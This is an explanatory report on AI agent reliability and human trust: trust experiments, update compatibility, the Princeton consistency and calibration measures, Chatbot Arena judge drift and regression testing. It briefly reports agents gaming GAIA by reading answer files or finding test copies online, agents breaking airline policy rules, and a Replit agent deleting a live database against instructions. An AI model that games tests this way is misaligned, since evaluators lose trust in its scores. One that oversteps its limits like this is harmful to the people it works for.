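| Confident errors | Total earnings from question 19 onward | Average bet, last 20 questions | Correct judgements, last 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 207¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% |
| 1 | 188¢ | 6.4¢ | 88% |
| 3 | 193¢ | 5.9¢ | 82% |
| 5 | 158¢ | 5.3¢ | 90% |
| 7 | 147¢ | 5.5¢ | 86% |
| 9 | 118¢ | 5.8¢ | 84% |

A single error had no clear effect on how much participants bet. After five errors, their ability to judge the answers eventually recovered almost to the control group's level, but they still bet 1.5 cents less than that group.

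This caution was a reasonable response to the evidence participants had, although their trust was too low for the system's actual reliability. By the end of the game, someone in the control group could expect to have seen about 16 answers with confidence of at least 70%, all of them right. Someone who had seen five confident errors could expect about 14 right and 5 wrong, an accuracy of 74%. The AI had gone back to its old behaviour, but participants had no way to know that the problem was over. Users of a commercial product are in the same position after it performs badly for a week without explanation.

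Mistrust also spread from one kind of question to another. In another version of the game, the confident errors affected only trivia questions or only mathematics questions. Bets fell by about 0.9 cents on the affected kind and 0.5 cents on the other. By contrast, Lee and See describe studies of industrial control in which a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. This may be because an operator knows that two pumps have separate controllers, whereas someone using a chatbot sees one product and can't tell whether a failure in arithmetic means it is also unreliable about contracts.

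The game lasted less than seven minutes on average, and winning and losing bets had equal stakes. Most importantly, participants learned the truth after every answer. A department that never discovers a missed clause has no reason to lose trust, however inconsistent its reviewer is. Dietvorst and colleagues likewise expected people to use algorithms more readily when they don't see the algorithms' errors. This seriously limits the claim that inconsistency undermines trust, because fluent reviews can hide the omissions that ought to make people cautious.

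### Learning where a system fails

People who use a system repeatedly build up a picture of what it does well. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes an ideal version of this mental model as a function:

m: x → {T, F}

For each input, such as a contract, a user decides whether to trust the system to handle it correctly. A user with perfect judgment would accept every correct answer and reject every wrong one. Real users have only a rough sense of when to trust the system, which they learn from limited experience.

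Agent A always fails the same tasks, so it is possible for lawyers to have a perfect rule for which of its reviews to accept. Because Agent B may fail at any task, no such rule can exist for it, and the lawyers can only accept all its reviews, reject them all, or check them.

People can also draw false lessons from random failures. Suppose half the department's contracts are leases and agent B gets two reviews wrong. There is a 50% chance that both errors will involve the same type of contract. If both are leases, the lawyers may decide to review leases by hand, which takes more time but doesn't make agent B any better at reviewing the remaining contracts.

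Lee and See report evidence that predictability affects trust separately from the size of an error. In studies of automatic control, a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large fault that produced a constant error. Operators could work out how to compensate for the constant error. People were also willing to rely on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. This evidence about inconsistency is more direct than that from the forecasting experiments, though much of it comes from simplified simulations of industrial plants.

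Trust usually recovers gradually after a temporary fault. With a permanent fault, it declines until operators understand the problem and learn to work around it. But operators must keep using the system for trust to recover. An operator who switches to manual control can no longer see whether the automatic controller has improved, which may be why trust often fails to recover fully. Similarly, a legal department that cancelled its subscription to an AI tool after a bad month would not see whether the tool had improved.

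### When a better update makes the team worse

An update can suddenly make a person's accurate mental model of an AI out of date. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied people who make decisions with an AI's advice. They found that an update can make the AI more accurate but the team of human and AI less successful. People keep relying on the AI in cases where the old version was right and the new version is wrong, as with the contract reviewer's negative flips.

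The researchers call an update compatible if it fits what users have learned from the previous version. They tested ordinary machine-learning methods on three high-stakes classification tasks and found that these did not produce compatible updates. Their remedy was to change what the training penalises. In outline, the new objective is:

total penalty = ordinary error + λ × new errors

Negative flips are errors a new model makes on cases the old model got right, and λ sets how much extra weight they receive in training. When λ is zero, training gives no weight to compatibility with the old model. A higher λ preserves more of the old model's correct answers but may reduce overall accuracy.

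The earlier example of an update to the contract reviewer shows what this trade-off might be worth. The update raised accuracy from 80% to 85%, but 4% of contracts were negative flips, so the department's gain fell from £8,000 to £4,000 per 100 contracts until its lawyers learned the new pattern. Suppose the vendor could offer a version with 83% accuracy and only 1% negative flips. The department would gain £7,000 per 100 contracts before its lawyers learned the new pattern. Once they knew exactly which contracts each version could handle, the gain would be £8,500 with the more accurate version and £8,300 with the more compatible one. If learning took 100 contracts, the more accurate version would need another 1,500 to make up its initial £3,000 shortfall.

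The calculation holds only if the lawyers had a good mental model of where the old version would fail. New customers should prefer the version with 85% accuracy, and so should a department that checks every review anyway. Compatibility also matters little if the old version failed at random, because nobody could have learned where it would fail.

Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* (2019), which some of the researchers wrote to explain the work, criticized developers' usual way of updating models for ignoring how people had learned to trust and use them. A provider with millions of customers has a further problem, because those customers have not all learned the same things. An update could match lawyers' expectations and still break programmers' expectations.

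### Relying on a system without trusting it

Some people misuse an inconsistent system even though they know it makes mistakes, because distrust is only one influence on what they do. Lee and See found that people with little confidence in their own ability were more inclined to use automation. In one study, errors by a vehicle navigation aid reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city, where they were confident, than in an unfamiliar one.

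The same pattern would be worrying in a legal department. A partner who has negotiated hundreds of leases could easily stop using the AI reviewer after one bad result, whereas a trainee might keep using it because he doubts he could do better. The trainee would also be less likely than the partner to recognise the next error.

People's stated preferences also don't reliably predict their behaviour. Lee and See cite research in which people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but were more likely to reject help from the automated ones. A user who criticises a chatbot and then copies its answer shows the opposite mismatch. Both are reasons to observe what people do as well as ask them how they feel.

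Over-reliance can also come from divided attention. In experiments described by Lee and See, people who monitored highly reliable automation while doing other tasks often missed its failures, while people whose only task was monitoring detected almost all of them. Repeat experiments found the same result with experienced pilots and, separately, with infrequent faults. Parasuraman and Riley therefore list the reliability and consistency of automation among the factors that affect how people monitor it.

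Greater reliability can reduce the benefit of human checking if people become less alert. Suppose an AI reviewer makes mistakes in 20% of its reviews and an alert lawyer catches 90% of them, leaving mistakes in 2% of the finished reviews. If a better AI reviewer makes mistakes in only 5% but the lawyer relaxes and catches just half, mistakes remain in 2.5%. The department's finished work is then slightly worse, even though the AI makes mistakes in a quarter as many reviews. One remedy, tested in a flight simulation, was to return the monitoring task to people for ten minutes, which substantially improved their detection of later failures.

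Relying on AI without checking it is sometimes sensible. Lee and See note that it may be right to rely on imperfect automation, despite some wrong outcomes, when constant monitoring would take too many resources. Someone looking for staff party ideas could tolerate far lower reliability than a legal department could. The rate at which people accept AI answers without checking them therefore doesn't, by itself, measure misuse.

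Surveys also need to be read with caution. Huang and colleagues (2026), at Anthropic, surveyed more than 80,000 people about AI, and the most common concern was unreliability. Yet use has continued to grow, and ChatGPT alone already had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. Both can be true because the most common concern may not be one that most people share, or one strong enough to make them stop using AI, and a count of users includes people who check everything.

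People may also respond to unreliability by changing which tasks they delegate. A lawyer could use an AI system every day to find clauses that she can quickly verify, but never to tell her that a clause is absent. She could be using the system more often while sincerely worrying about its reliability, and her reliance on it could still be warranted. If she had the same worry but didn't check the contract whenever the system's review mentioned no renewal clause, she would be misusing the system despite distrusting it. Her survey responses and login counts could be the same in both cases, so an employer would need to know what she does with each of the system's answers.

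## Measuring consistency, robustness and predictability

A lawyer deciding which AI reviews to check needs to know more than how often the system is right. Rabanser and colleagues, a group at Princeton University, proposed twelve measures that could help and used them to test agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest model came out in March 2024 and the newest in May 2026. The researchers drew on what engineers and regulators demand of aircraft, nuclear reactors, cars and other dangerous machinery, and grouped the measures into four dimensions:

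| Dimension | What it measures | In the contract case |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of the same task go the same way | Five reviews of one contract agree about renewal |
| Robustness | Whether the success rate holds up when wording, formats or tools change | A hastily typed instruction works as well as a careful one |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches actual success | The reviewer is less confident about the reviews it gets wrong |
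| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm that could do | The reviewer doesn't send one client's contract to another |

Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The measures are meant to separate reliability from accuracy, so an agent that rarely succeeds can still score well. The scores are useful only alongside the agent's success rate.

### How the Princeton tests worked

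Rabanser and colleagues used two sets of tasks. The first was 165 questions from GAIA, which require an agent to browse the web, read files and combine what it finds. People typically answer more than 90% of GAIA questions correctly. The second set came from the airline part of τ-bench, the customer-service test. Another team had found errors in 24 of its 50 tasks, including wrong answer keys, so Rabanser and colleagues kept only the other 26.

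In the paper, the researchers ran each task five times in identical form, at a temperature of zero where the model allowed it. They then repeated the tasks with reworded instructions, with faults in the agent's tools, and with changes to the data format. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence that it had succeeded, from 0 to 100. They used GPT-4o to check the run records for broken rules.

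Some agents were able to look up the answers. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the website that accompanies the paper, the file containing each GAIA question also contained the answer, and the agent had access to its folder. Other agents found copies of the test online. The researchers blocked these routes before producing their final results. Otherwise, an agent that looked up the same answer five times would have seemed both capable and consistent.

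### Outcome consistency, worked by hand

The most important of the consistency measures asks whether an agent gets the same result each time it attempts a task. If it succeeds on a share p of its runs at a task, its score for that task is

(2p − 1)²

and its outcome consistency is the average over all the tasks. A task that the agent always solves scores 1, and so does a task it never solves. A task it solves half the time scores 0. At p = 0.8, the score is 0.6², or 0.36. Agent A, which always solves 80% of its tasks and never solves the rest, therefore has an outcome consistency of 1. Agent B, which has an 80% chance on every task, has an outcome consistency of 0.36.

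The formula rescales the rate at which two independent runs of a task agree, so that 50%, the rate for two coin tosses, becomes 0 and 100% becomes 1. Both runs succeed with probability p² and both fail with probability (1 − p)², so B's results agree 68% of the time, which rescales to 0.36.

In practice, nobody knows p. Testers estimate it from a few runs, and this flatters an inconsistent system. Suppose B attempts a task five times:

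| Successes in five runs | Chance of this result | Score for the task |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 32.8% | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 41.6% | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 25.6% | 0.04 |

The average score is 0.328 × 1 + 0.416 × 0.36 + 0.256 × 0.04, or about 0.49, but B's true outcome consistency is 0.36. Five runs often agree by chance. They also cannot split evenly, so no task can score 0.

With K independent runs per task and a true value of C, the expected score is C + (1 − C)/K. Twenty runs would bring B's expected score down to 0.39. A tester who can't do that many runs can remove the bias by multiplying the measured score by K, subtracting 1 and dividing by K − 1. For B, that gives (5 × 0.488 − 1)/4 = 0.36, the true value.

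The Princeton University team chose not to make this adjustment. An earlier version of its formula had a different fault, which four readers spotted. It gave 0 to every task with mixed results, whether the agent had succeeded in four runs out of five or only three. When the team corrected this, it decided to describe the runs it had observed rather than estimate how the agent would behave in others. That is a legitimate way to summarize an experiment, but a legal department cares about how the agent will behave in future runs.

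The difference is larger for τ-bench, where the published results appear to come from three runs of each task instead of five. Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives an accuracy of 79.5%. Three runs of each of the 26 tasks make 78 attempts, and 62 successes in 78 is 79.5%. Five runs would make 130 attempts, and no number of successes in 130 rounds to 79.5%. The outcome consistency of 0.829 also fits three runs. A task then scores 1 if its results all agree and 1/9 if they don't, and the average is 0.829 if the results agree on 21 tasks and differ on five.

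These numbers imply that GPT-5.5, with 62 successes, solved 18 or 19 of the 26 tasks on all three runs and 23 or 24 at least once. Its pass^3 (success on all three runs) was about 70%, and its pass@3 (success on at least one) about 90%. Adjusting for the small number of runs lowers its outcome consistency from 0.83 to 0.74. At that level, two new runs of the same task would agree about 87% of the time.

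### How much a single-run score can vary

Many published scores come from one run of each task. Outcome consistency makes it possible to work out how much such a score would vary if someone repeated the test. For T tasks and independent runs, the standard deviation is

√((1 − C) / 4T)

For GPT-5.5 on the 26 airline tasks, the standard deviation of the score from a single run is about 5 percentage points, so the same agent could easily score 75% one day and 85% the next. On GAIA, the standard deviation is about 3 points because there are many more tasks, even though the model is less consistent.

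A study at KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, examined this noise with 60,000 runs on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems for agents to fix. On 500 tasks, the formula gives agent B's score a standard deviation of 1.8 points, while agent A's score would not change between runs. If B led a similar agent by two points after one run of each, that would be very weak evidence that B was better.

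### Steps, costs and useful variation

One measure of consistency compares how often an agent uses each kind of action from run to run, and another compares the order of the actions. Suppose an agent searches, opens a file, searches again and answers. On the next run it searches twice, opens the file and answers. The mix of actions is identical, so the first measure gives 1. Turning one four-step sequence into the other takes two changes, so the second gives 1 − 2/4, or 0.5. In the Princeton tests, agents were much more consistent in their mix of actions than in the order of those actions.

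Another measure is how much cost, time and the use of other resources vary between runs. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a data-analysis agent that uses 1,000 tokens on one run and 50,000 on an identical request. An organisation could not set a sensible budget for such an agent, even if it always got the right answer.

However, variation can be useful, and not only in brainstorming, because an agent that can try another route may get past an obstacle that would stop a more rigid one. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and advise users to leave out or reinterpret any measure that conflicts with their purpose. For example, an auditor who has to trace how a decision was made may need the steps to be consistent, while a lawyer who only wants every renewal clause found can ignore the order of the steps.

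The standard consistency score gives equal weight to outcomes, actions and resources. On GAIA, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.84 for outcomes but 0.75 for consistency overall, because its actions and resource use varied more than its outcomes.

The measures also provide little information about failures. According to Princeton University's *Methodology* page, they compare actions only across successful runs. Outcome consistency shows that an agent failed a task five times, but not whether it made the same mistake each time. *Consistency Amplifies* (2026) addresses this gap by studying agents that fail the same way each time. Anyone who uses agreement between runs as a check, such as a lawyer, would have a reason to look into five different mistakes but not five identical ones.

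### Robustness to wording, formats and faults

Each robustness measure is an agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its original accuracy. An agent that falls from 80% to 72% when users reword their requests scores 0.90. The score cannot exceed 1, so an agent gets no extra credit for being more accurate under the changed conditions than it was originally.

This cap introduces a bias opposite to the one in outcome consistency. Suppose rewording has no effect on an agent that is 80% accurate, but chance moves its second score to 76% half the time and 84% the other half. Without the cap, the ratios of 0.95 and 1.05 average 1. The cap lowers 1.05 to 1, so the average falls to 0.975 and the agent appears slightly fragile.

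GPT-4o wrote the reworded instructions, mostly in the style of someone typing quickly, with abbreviations, typos and missing words. One GAIA task is to find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version names France and Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify them. A stronger kind of rewording, not used in the main results, changed "3 checked bags" in an airline task to three bags that the customer will "have with me", which could mean hand luggage. A change in accuracy may therefore come partly from a change in the task.

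Rewording instructions affected agents more than changing formats or giving them faulty tools. On Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the 15 agents' scores for reworded instructions range from 0.66 to 1.00. Their scores for changed formats, such as "January 15, 2024" instead of "2024-01-15", are all at least 0.91. With faulty tools, 14 agents scored at least 0.95 and one scored 0.62. Wording had a smaller effect on τ-bench for most leading models. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a slight misreading does less damage there because an airline agent has few valid actions to choose from. On GAIA, a misreading can start the agent on an entirely different search.

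The researchers find it surprising that agents cope with technical failures but not with rewording. The design of the fault test probably explains some of this. It disrupts 20% of the agent's calls to its tools, for instance with a timeout. But in the published pseudocode, the testing software retries each disrupted call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success respectively. All three retries fail for only 10.5% of disruptions (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so a failure reaches the agent on about 2% of its calls. An agent that makes 20 calls has a 65% chance of encountering no failures. High scores on such a mild test are weak evidence that an agent could handle a document server that keeps failing all day.

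### Whether stated confidence means anything

An agent that accurately flagged its likely errors could be useful even if it was often wrong, because people could check only the flagged results. The Princeton group uses three measures of this ability.

Calibration measures how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its actual success rate. The researchers sort tasks into ten groups by confidence, from 0–10% to 90–100%, and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each. If an agent is right on 60% of the tasks where it states 80% confidence, that group has a gap of 0.2. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight, and subtract the result from 1 to get the calibration score.

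Discrimination is how well a system's confidence scores separate its successes from its failures. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means every success received higher confidence than every failure.

The Brier score combines both. For each task, the researchers square the difference between the system's confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). They then average the squares and subtract that average from 1. Squaring penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. A wrong answer with 90% confidence has a squared error of 0.81, compared with 0.25 for one with 50% confidence.

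Suppose four contract reviewers each get seven reviews right out of ten but report their confidence differently:

| Stated confidence | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every review | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 95% on every review | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 90% when right, 80% when wrong | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 90% when right, 10% when wrong | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

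The reviewer that always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help a lawyer choose which reviews to check. The one that reports 90% or 80% is badly calibrated, yet a lawyer who learned the pattern could find all three mistakes by checking every review scored below 90%. Their Brier scores are almost the same, so anyone who plans to check only some of the results should measure discrimination separately.

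The Brier score also depends more on accuracy than it seems to. A system that succeeds on a share p of its tasks and always gives p as its confidence scores 1 − p(1 − p). This is 0.75 for a system that is right half the time and 0.95 for one that is right 95% of the time, although neither system's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash was right on 79.2% of its GAIA attempts and had a Brier score of 0.80, but it would have scored 0.84 by always giving 79% as its confidence. GPT-5.5 scored 0.80, compared with the 0.77 it would have scored by always giving its own accuracy as its confidence.

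Rabanser and colleagues asked the agents to rate themselves because most customers cannot see a model's internal probabilities. They acknowledge that more sophisticated methods exist, such as training a separate program to predict failures. Their results therefore show how useful the agents' self-ratings are, and a company with enough records of past mistakes might predict failures better.

### How often agents break rules

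To calculate the safety score, the researchers multiply the share of tasks on which an agent broke a rule by the average severity of the violations, then subtract the result from 1. Violations include refunding the wrong amount and failing to check a customer's identity. Low severity counts as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1. The researchers leave safety out of the overall reliability score because averaging could hide a rare disaster.

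The safety score is also an average and can have the same effect. GPT-5.5 scored 0.96 on the airline tasks. It broke a rule in 6.4% of cases, which is consistent with 5 of 78 attempts. The average severity of these violations was 0.6, which is higher than the value assigned to a medium violation, so GPT-4o must have rated at least one as high. An airline would want to know about a high-severity violation, but the score of 0.96 doesn't show that one occurred.

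The paper argues that such tests could have given early warning of real failures, such as when an AI coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. This is plausible, but the claim is made in hindsight. The researchers did not test that agent, and airline tasks would not have shown how it treated databases. A company would need to test its agent with rules and tools like those the agent will have in actual use.

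### Results for particular models

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with the Brier score standing for predictability. Rabanser and colleagues found only small improvements over 24 months of new models, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. The figures for individual models, including those on Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google, show a more varied picture:

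| Model and release date | Test | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | GAIA | 52.5% | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (April 2025) | GAIA | 46.7% | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | GAIA | 76.2% | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | GAIA | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) | GAIA | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
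| Gemini 2.5 Pro | τ-bench | 71.8% | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | τ-bench | 59.0% | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | τ-bench | 82.1% | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.5 | τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | τ-bench | 80.8% | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.52 |

The newer Gemini models were better calibrated than the older ones on both tests, but their discrimination on GAIA fell, sharply in the case of Flash. Gemini 3.5 Flash's average stated confidence is close to its overall success rate, but its confidence on a given task says very little about whether it will succeed on that task. A legal department therefore could not use it to decide which reviews to check.

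OpenAI's models improved on the airline tasks. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives a discrimination score of 0.57, compared with 0.72 for GPT-5.5. However, GPT-5.5 failed only 16 attempts, so a few unusual failures could have changed its score considerably. The researchers also tested whether agents could raise their accuracy on τ-bench by setting aside the tasks where their confidence was lowest. Most did no better than by setting tasks aside at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest ability to do this.

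Models that did well on one test did not always do well on the other. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives it an overall reliability of 0.89 on τ-bench but 0.79 on GAIA. Its results were far less consistent on GAIA, where its outcome consistency, adjusted for the number of runs, is 0.50, so two new runs would disagree about a quarter of the time. Testing it only on τ-bench's airline tasks would have overstated its consistency.

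### Why weak models can be consistent

Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a problem in more ways. Google's Flash models, which it designs for speed and low cost, matched or beat the Pro models of similar age on outcome consistency in both tests. But the gaps on τ-bench amount to two tasks out of 26, and Gemini 3.5 Flash is three months newer than the Pro model it beat.

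Some small models are consistent because they consistently fail. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives the model an accuracy of 20.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.76, not far below GPT-5.5's 0.83. The model's overall reliability score is 0.70, although it failed most attempts and broke a rule in nearly two-thirds of cases.

The same effect makes outcome consistency a poor measure of how agents cope with harder or longer tasks. On GAIA, some agents became less consistent as the questions got harder and others became more consistent, probably because they failed the hardest questions every time. If an agent's chance of success falls from 90% on short tasks to 50% on medium ones and 10% on long ones, its outcome consistency falls from 0.64 to 0 and then rises back to 0.64. Its chance of succeeding five times in a row falls from 59% to 3% and then to 0.001%,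 which describes its users' experience much better. Khanal and colleagues (2026) studied how reliability falls as tasks get longer. Their work addresses this question more directly than the Princeton tests, which did not vary length on its own.

### Would more capable models be reliable anyway?

Rabanser and colleagues argue for measuring reliability separately from capability because agents remain far from 100% accuracy on realistic tests, and researchers keep designing harder ones. Separate measurement would be unnecessary if enough capability brought reliability with it, and they agree that a model that never failed could even be perfectly calibrated, by always claiming certainty.

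The formula for outcome consistency shows that the objection is partly right. An agent with an average accuracy of p must have an outcome consistency of at least (2p − 1)², however its successes are spread over the tasks. At 80% accuracy, the score can be anything from 0.36 to 1, so measuring it adds a lot of information. At 95%, it must be at least 0.81, and at 99% at least 0.96. Greater capability therefore raises the minimum consistency, but this mainly matters at higher accuracies than these agents reached. Their best average across the two tests was 80%.

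More recent evidence on this point is limited. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, runs a related set of airline tasks called τ²-bench. On 20 November 2026, GPT-5.1 had the highest score, 80.0%. It is older than several models in the Princeton study, so the ranking is not a good guide to what the newest models can do.

A reviewer that is right 99% of the time must be highly consistent by this measure, but its remaining failures can still be serious. The formula treats a spelling mistake the same as a missed clause that costs the company three years' fees, and it doesn't show whether lawyers could predict the failures.

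### How far the results support a claim about the industry

The paper describes reliability as having plateaued across the industry. The evidence is thin for such a broad claim, since it comes from two sets of tasks, three companies and one scaffold per test, and the researchers warn that their tests cover only a small part of what agents do. Some of the results also fit the claim poorly. Overall reliability on GAIA rose from 0.74 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.84 for Gemini 3.5 Flash in 13 months, although Princeton University reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced.

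The equal weights also limit how large the improvement can look, because robustness makes up a third of the overall score and was already close to its maximum for most agents. If the fault test is too easy, those high scores are not evidence of either progress or stagnation. It is also difficult to compare the growth of reliability with that of accuracy, because a gain of 0.1 in a score that combines several measures has no natural equivalent in percentage points of accuracy.

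Averaged across both tests, accuracy rises from 16.7% for the least accurate agent to 80.0% for the most accurate. Overall reliability rises only from 0.69 to 0.87, but this cuts the shortfall from a perfect score by more than half, from 0.31 to 0.13. Whether that improvement is small depends on what makes up the remaining 0.13. Most users would not care if an agent searched in a slightly different order each time, but they would care if it could not recognise its mistakes.

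Very different agents can also have the same overall score. One agent on GAIA had an overall reliability of 0.82 with 25.7% accuracy, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same reliability with 76.2% accuracy. A department choosing a contract reviewer would do better to ignore the overall score and compare accuracy, outcome consistency and discrimination on its own contracts. The weighting of the dimensions doesn't affect the findings that outcomes often vary and that better calibration doesn't guarantee better discrimination.

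The results are also dated. On 25 November 2026, the tracker still listed the same 15 agents as the paper, and the newest model among them was six months old. The team had not had a chance to test Claude Opus 4.8, and GPT-6 Astra is also missing. Newer models may be considerably more consistent or better at recognising their own mistakes, but improvement from one model to the next was too uneven to estimate their scores by extending the trend.

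## How to tell whether the system changed or its judges did

Suppose the lawyers complain in October that their contract reviewer has got worse since July. The vendor may have changed it. But the lawyers may have had bad luck, since an unchanged reviewer that gets 80% of contracts right will get at least four of the next ten wrong about 12% of the time. They may have started giving it harder contracts because it did well on the easy ones. Or they may expect more than they did in July, perhaps because they have since used a better product.

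The right response depends on the cause. If the vendor changed the reviewer, the July test results no longer apply. If the lawyers' expectations rose, going back to the July version would not satisfy them.

### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

Chatbot Arena is a public website where people type a request and receive answers from two anonymous models. They then vote for one answer, declare a tie, or choose "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

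*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1,260,967 of these votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Both models in each vote were fixed versions, either dated snapshots or open models whose weights anyone can download. The paper compared votes on the same pair of models at different dates, so the arrival of better models on the site could not directly affect the result.

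The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had enough votes in both years to compare, and the share rose for every one of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

The ranking of the models held steady in 2024, which accounts for 92% of the votes. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share did not trend up or down, while "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month. If only one model in a pair had deteriorated, the ranking should have changed. The ranking was less steady in 2023, when there were few votes on a small set of early models.

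A change in who was voting does not explain the rise. Voters the researchers could track for at least a month became 1.90 points harsher per month. Newcomers also started out 1.25 points harsher for each month later they arrived.

Harder requests do not seem to explain most of the rise either. The trend was still 1.57 points a month after the researchers adjusted for the language, subject, difficulty and length of requests, and 1.30 points on easy requests in English. It was 1.16 points among models whose answers stayed about the same length, where a hidden change in how providers ran the models is less likely. Because these figures are smaller, other causes may explain part of the rise.

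New models improved a lot over the period. A typical model from August 2024 would have scored about 78% against one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet "both are bad" made up 19.4% of all votes, including those on new models, at the start and 20.6% at the end. People's standards seem to have risen about as fast as the models improved.

Chen and colleagues also tested a correction. For each of 18 models with many votes, they estimated the monthly drift from pairs that did not include that model, then subtracted it from the model's own results. The correction reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Without it, 17 of the 18 unchanged models would have appeared to get worse. However, the correction would also remove the effect of requests becoming harder for every model, so the result shows that the models shared the drift but not that the voters caused it.

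The data end in August 2024, so they can't show whether standards have kept rising. The study identifies voters by network address, so one "voter" may be a whole office. The records contain no text from the requests or answers, so the researchers had to rely on labels to measure difficulty. They could not check whether people judged the same answer more harshly, or whether harsher voters had higher standards or were just reading more carefully.

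A legal department could run a stricter test, because it has the July reviews on file. In October, it could mix some of them with new reviews of similar contracts, remove the dates, and ask the lawyers which ones are acceptable. Suppose the lawyers accepted 80% of the reviews in July, but in October they accept 70% of the new reviews and 72% of the July ones. The July reviews have not changed, so about eight points of the ten-point drop come from the lawyers. The other two could come from a change in the system, harder contracts or chance.

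Judges may be right to raise their standards. A lawyer who has learned to look for renewal clauses is right to reject a review she would have accepted in July. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting satisfaction by current standards alongside a measure that holds the standard fixed.

### Rerunning a fixed test

The most direct way to find out whether a system has become less accurate is to regularly rerun a fixed set of test cases with known answers. Each month, the department would send the same contracts with the same instructions and settings, and score the reviews against the same answer key. A change in the score could then still be due to chance, but not to harder contracts or higher expectations.

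Small changes take a surprisingly large test to detect. If the old and new versions review separate random samples of contracts, the number each version needs is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Telling 80% from 77% would require each version to review about 2,900 contracts.

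Giving both versions the same contracts can reduce this number, because some contracts are harder than others and the comparison no longer depends on which version happened to get them. The number needed is then roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × f / d²

Here d is the difference in accuracy between the two versions, and f is the share of contracts that only one version gets right. If 5% of contracts go from right to wrong and 2% go from wrong to right, d is 3 percentage points, f is 7%, and about 600 contracts are enough to detect the difference.

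That saving depends on the system being consistent. Agent B, which has an 80% chance of success on any task, would produce different results between two runs on about a third of the contracts by chance, so testing it would again take about 2,900 contracts. The department could instead run about 300 contracts ten times each, which gives similar precision but only shows whether the reviewer changed on those 300.

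With 100 contracts and a reviewer like agent B, the chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 77% is only about 8%, barely above the 5% chance of a false alarm. Detecting a fall of one point would take about 26,000 contracts per version. Small regressions can therefore go unnoticed even when a company tests its product, as happened with the 3% drop that Anthropic eventually found in Claude Code. Yet if a correct review earns £100 and a wrong one loses £900, a three-point fall costs £30,000 per thousand contracts.

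Frequent testing creates the opposite problem of false alarms. If nothing changes and each monthly test has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 46%. The department should therefore repeat the test before it complains to the vendor.

Regular tests also cost money. The DailyBench project ran a set of standard questions on five models four times a day. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the project stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

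### Comparing samples of answers

Looking for any change in a system's output, good or bad, often takes less work because it doesn't require an answer key and the prompts can be much shorter than a contract.

Suppose a tester repeatedly asks a contract reviewer whether a particular agreement renews automatically. In July, it answers "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30%. In October, the figures are 60% and 40%. One measure of the difference is the sum of the squared changes, which is 0.1² + 0.1², or 0.02. *AgentProv* (2026) uses the same calculation to detect changes in how often an agent chooses each of its tools.

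Even an unchanged system would produce some difference by chance. To allow for this, the tester can run a permutation test: pool all the answers, divide them at random into two groups, and calculate the difference again. Repeating this thousands of times shows how often chance alone produces a difference as large as the one observed.

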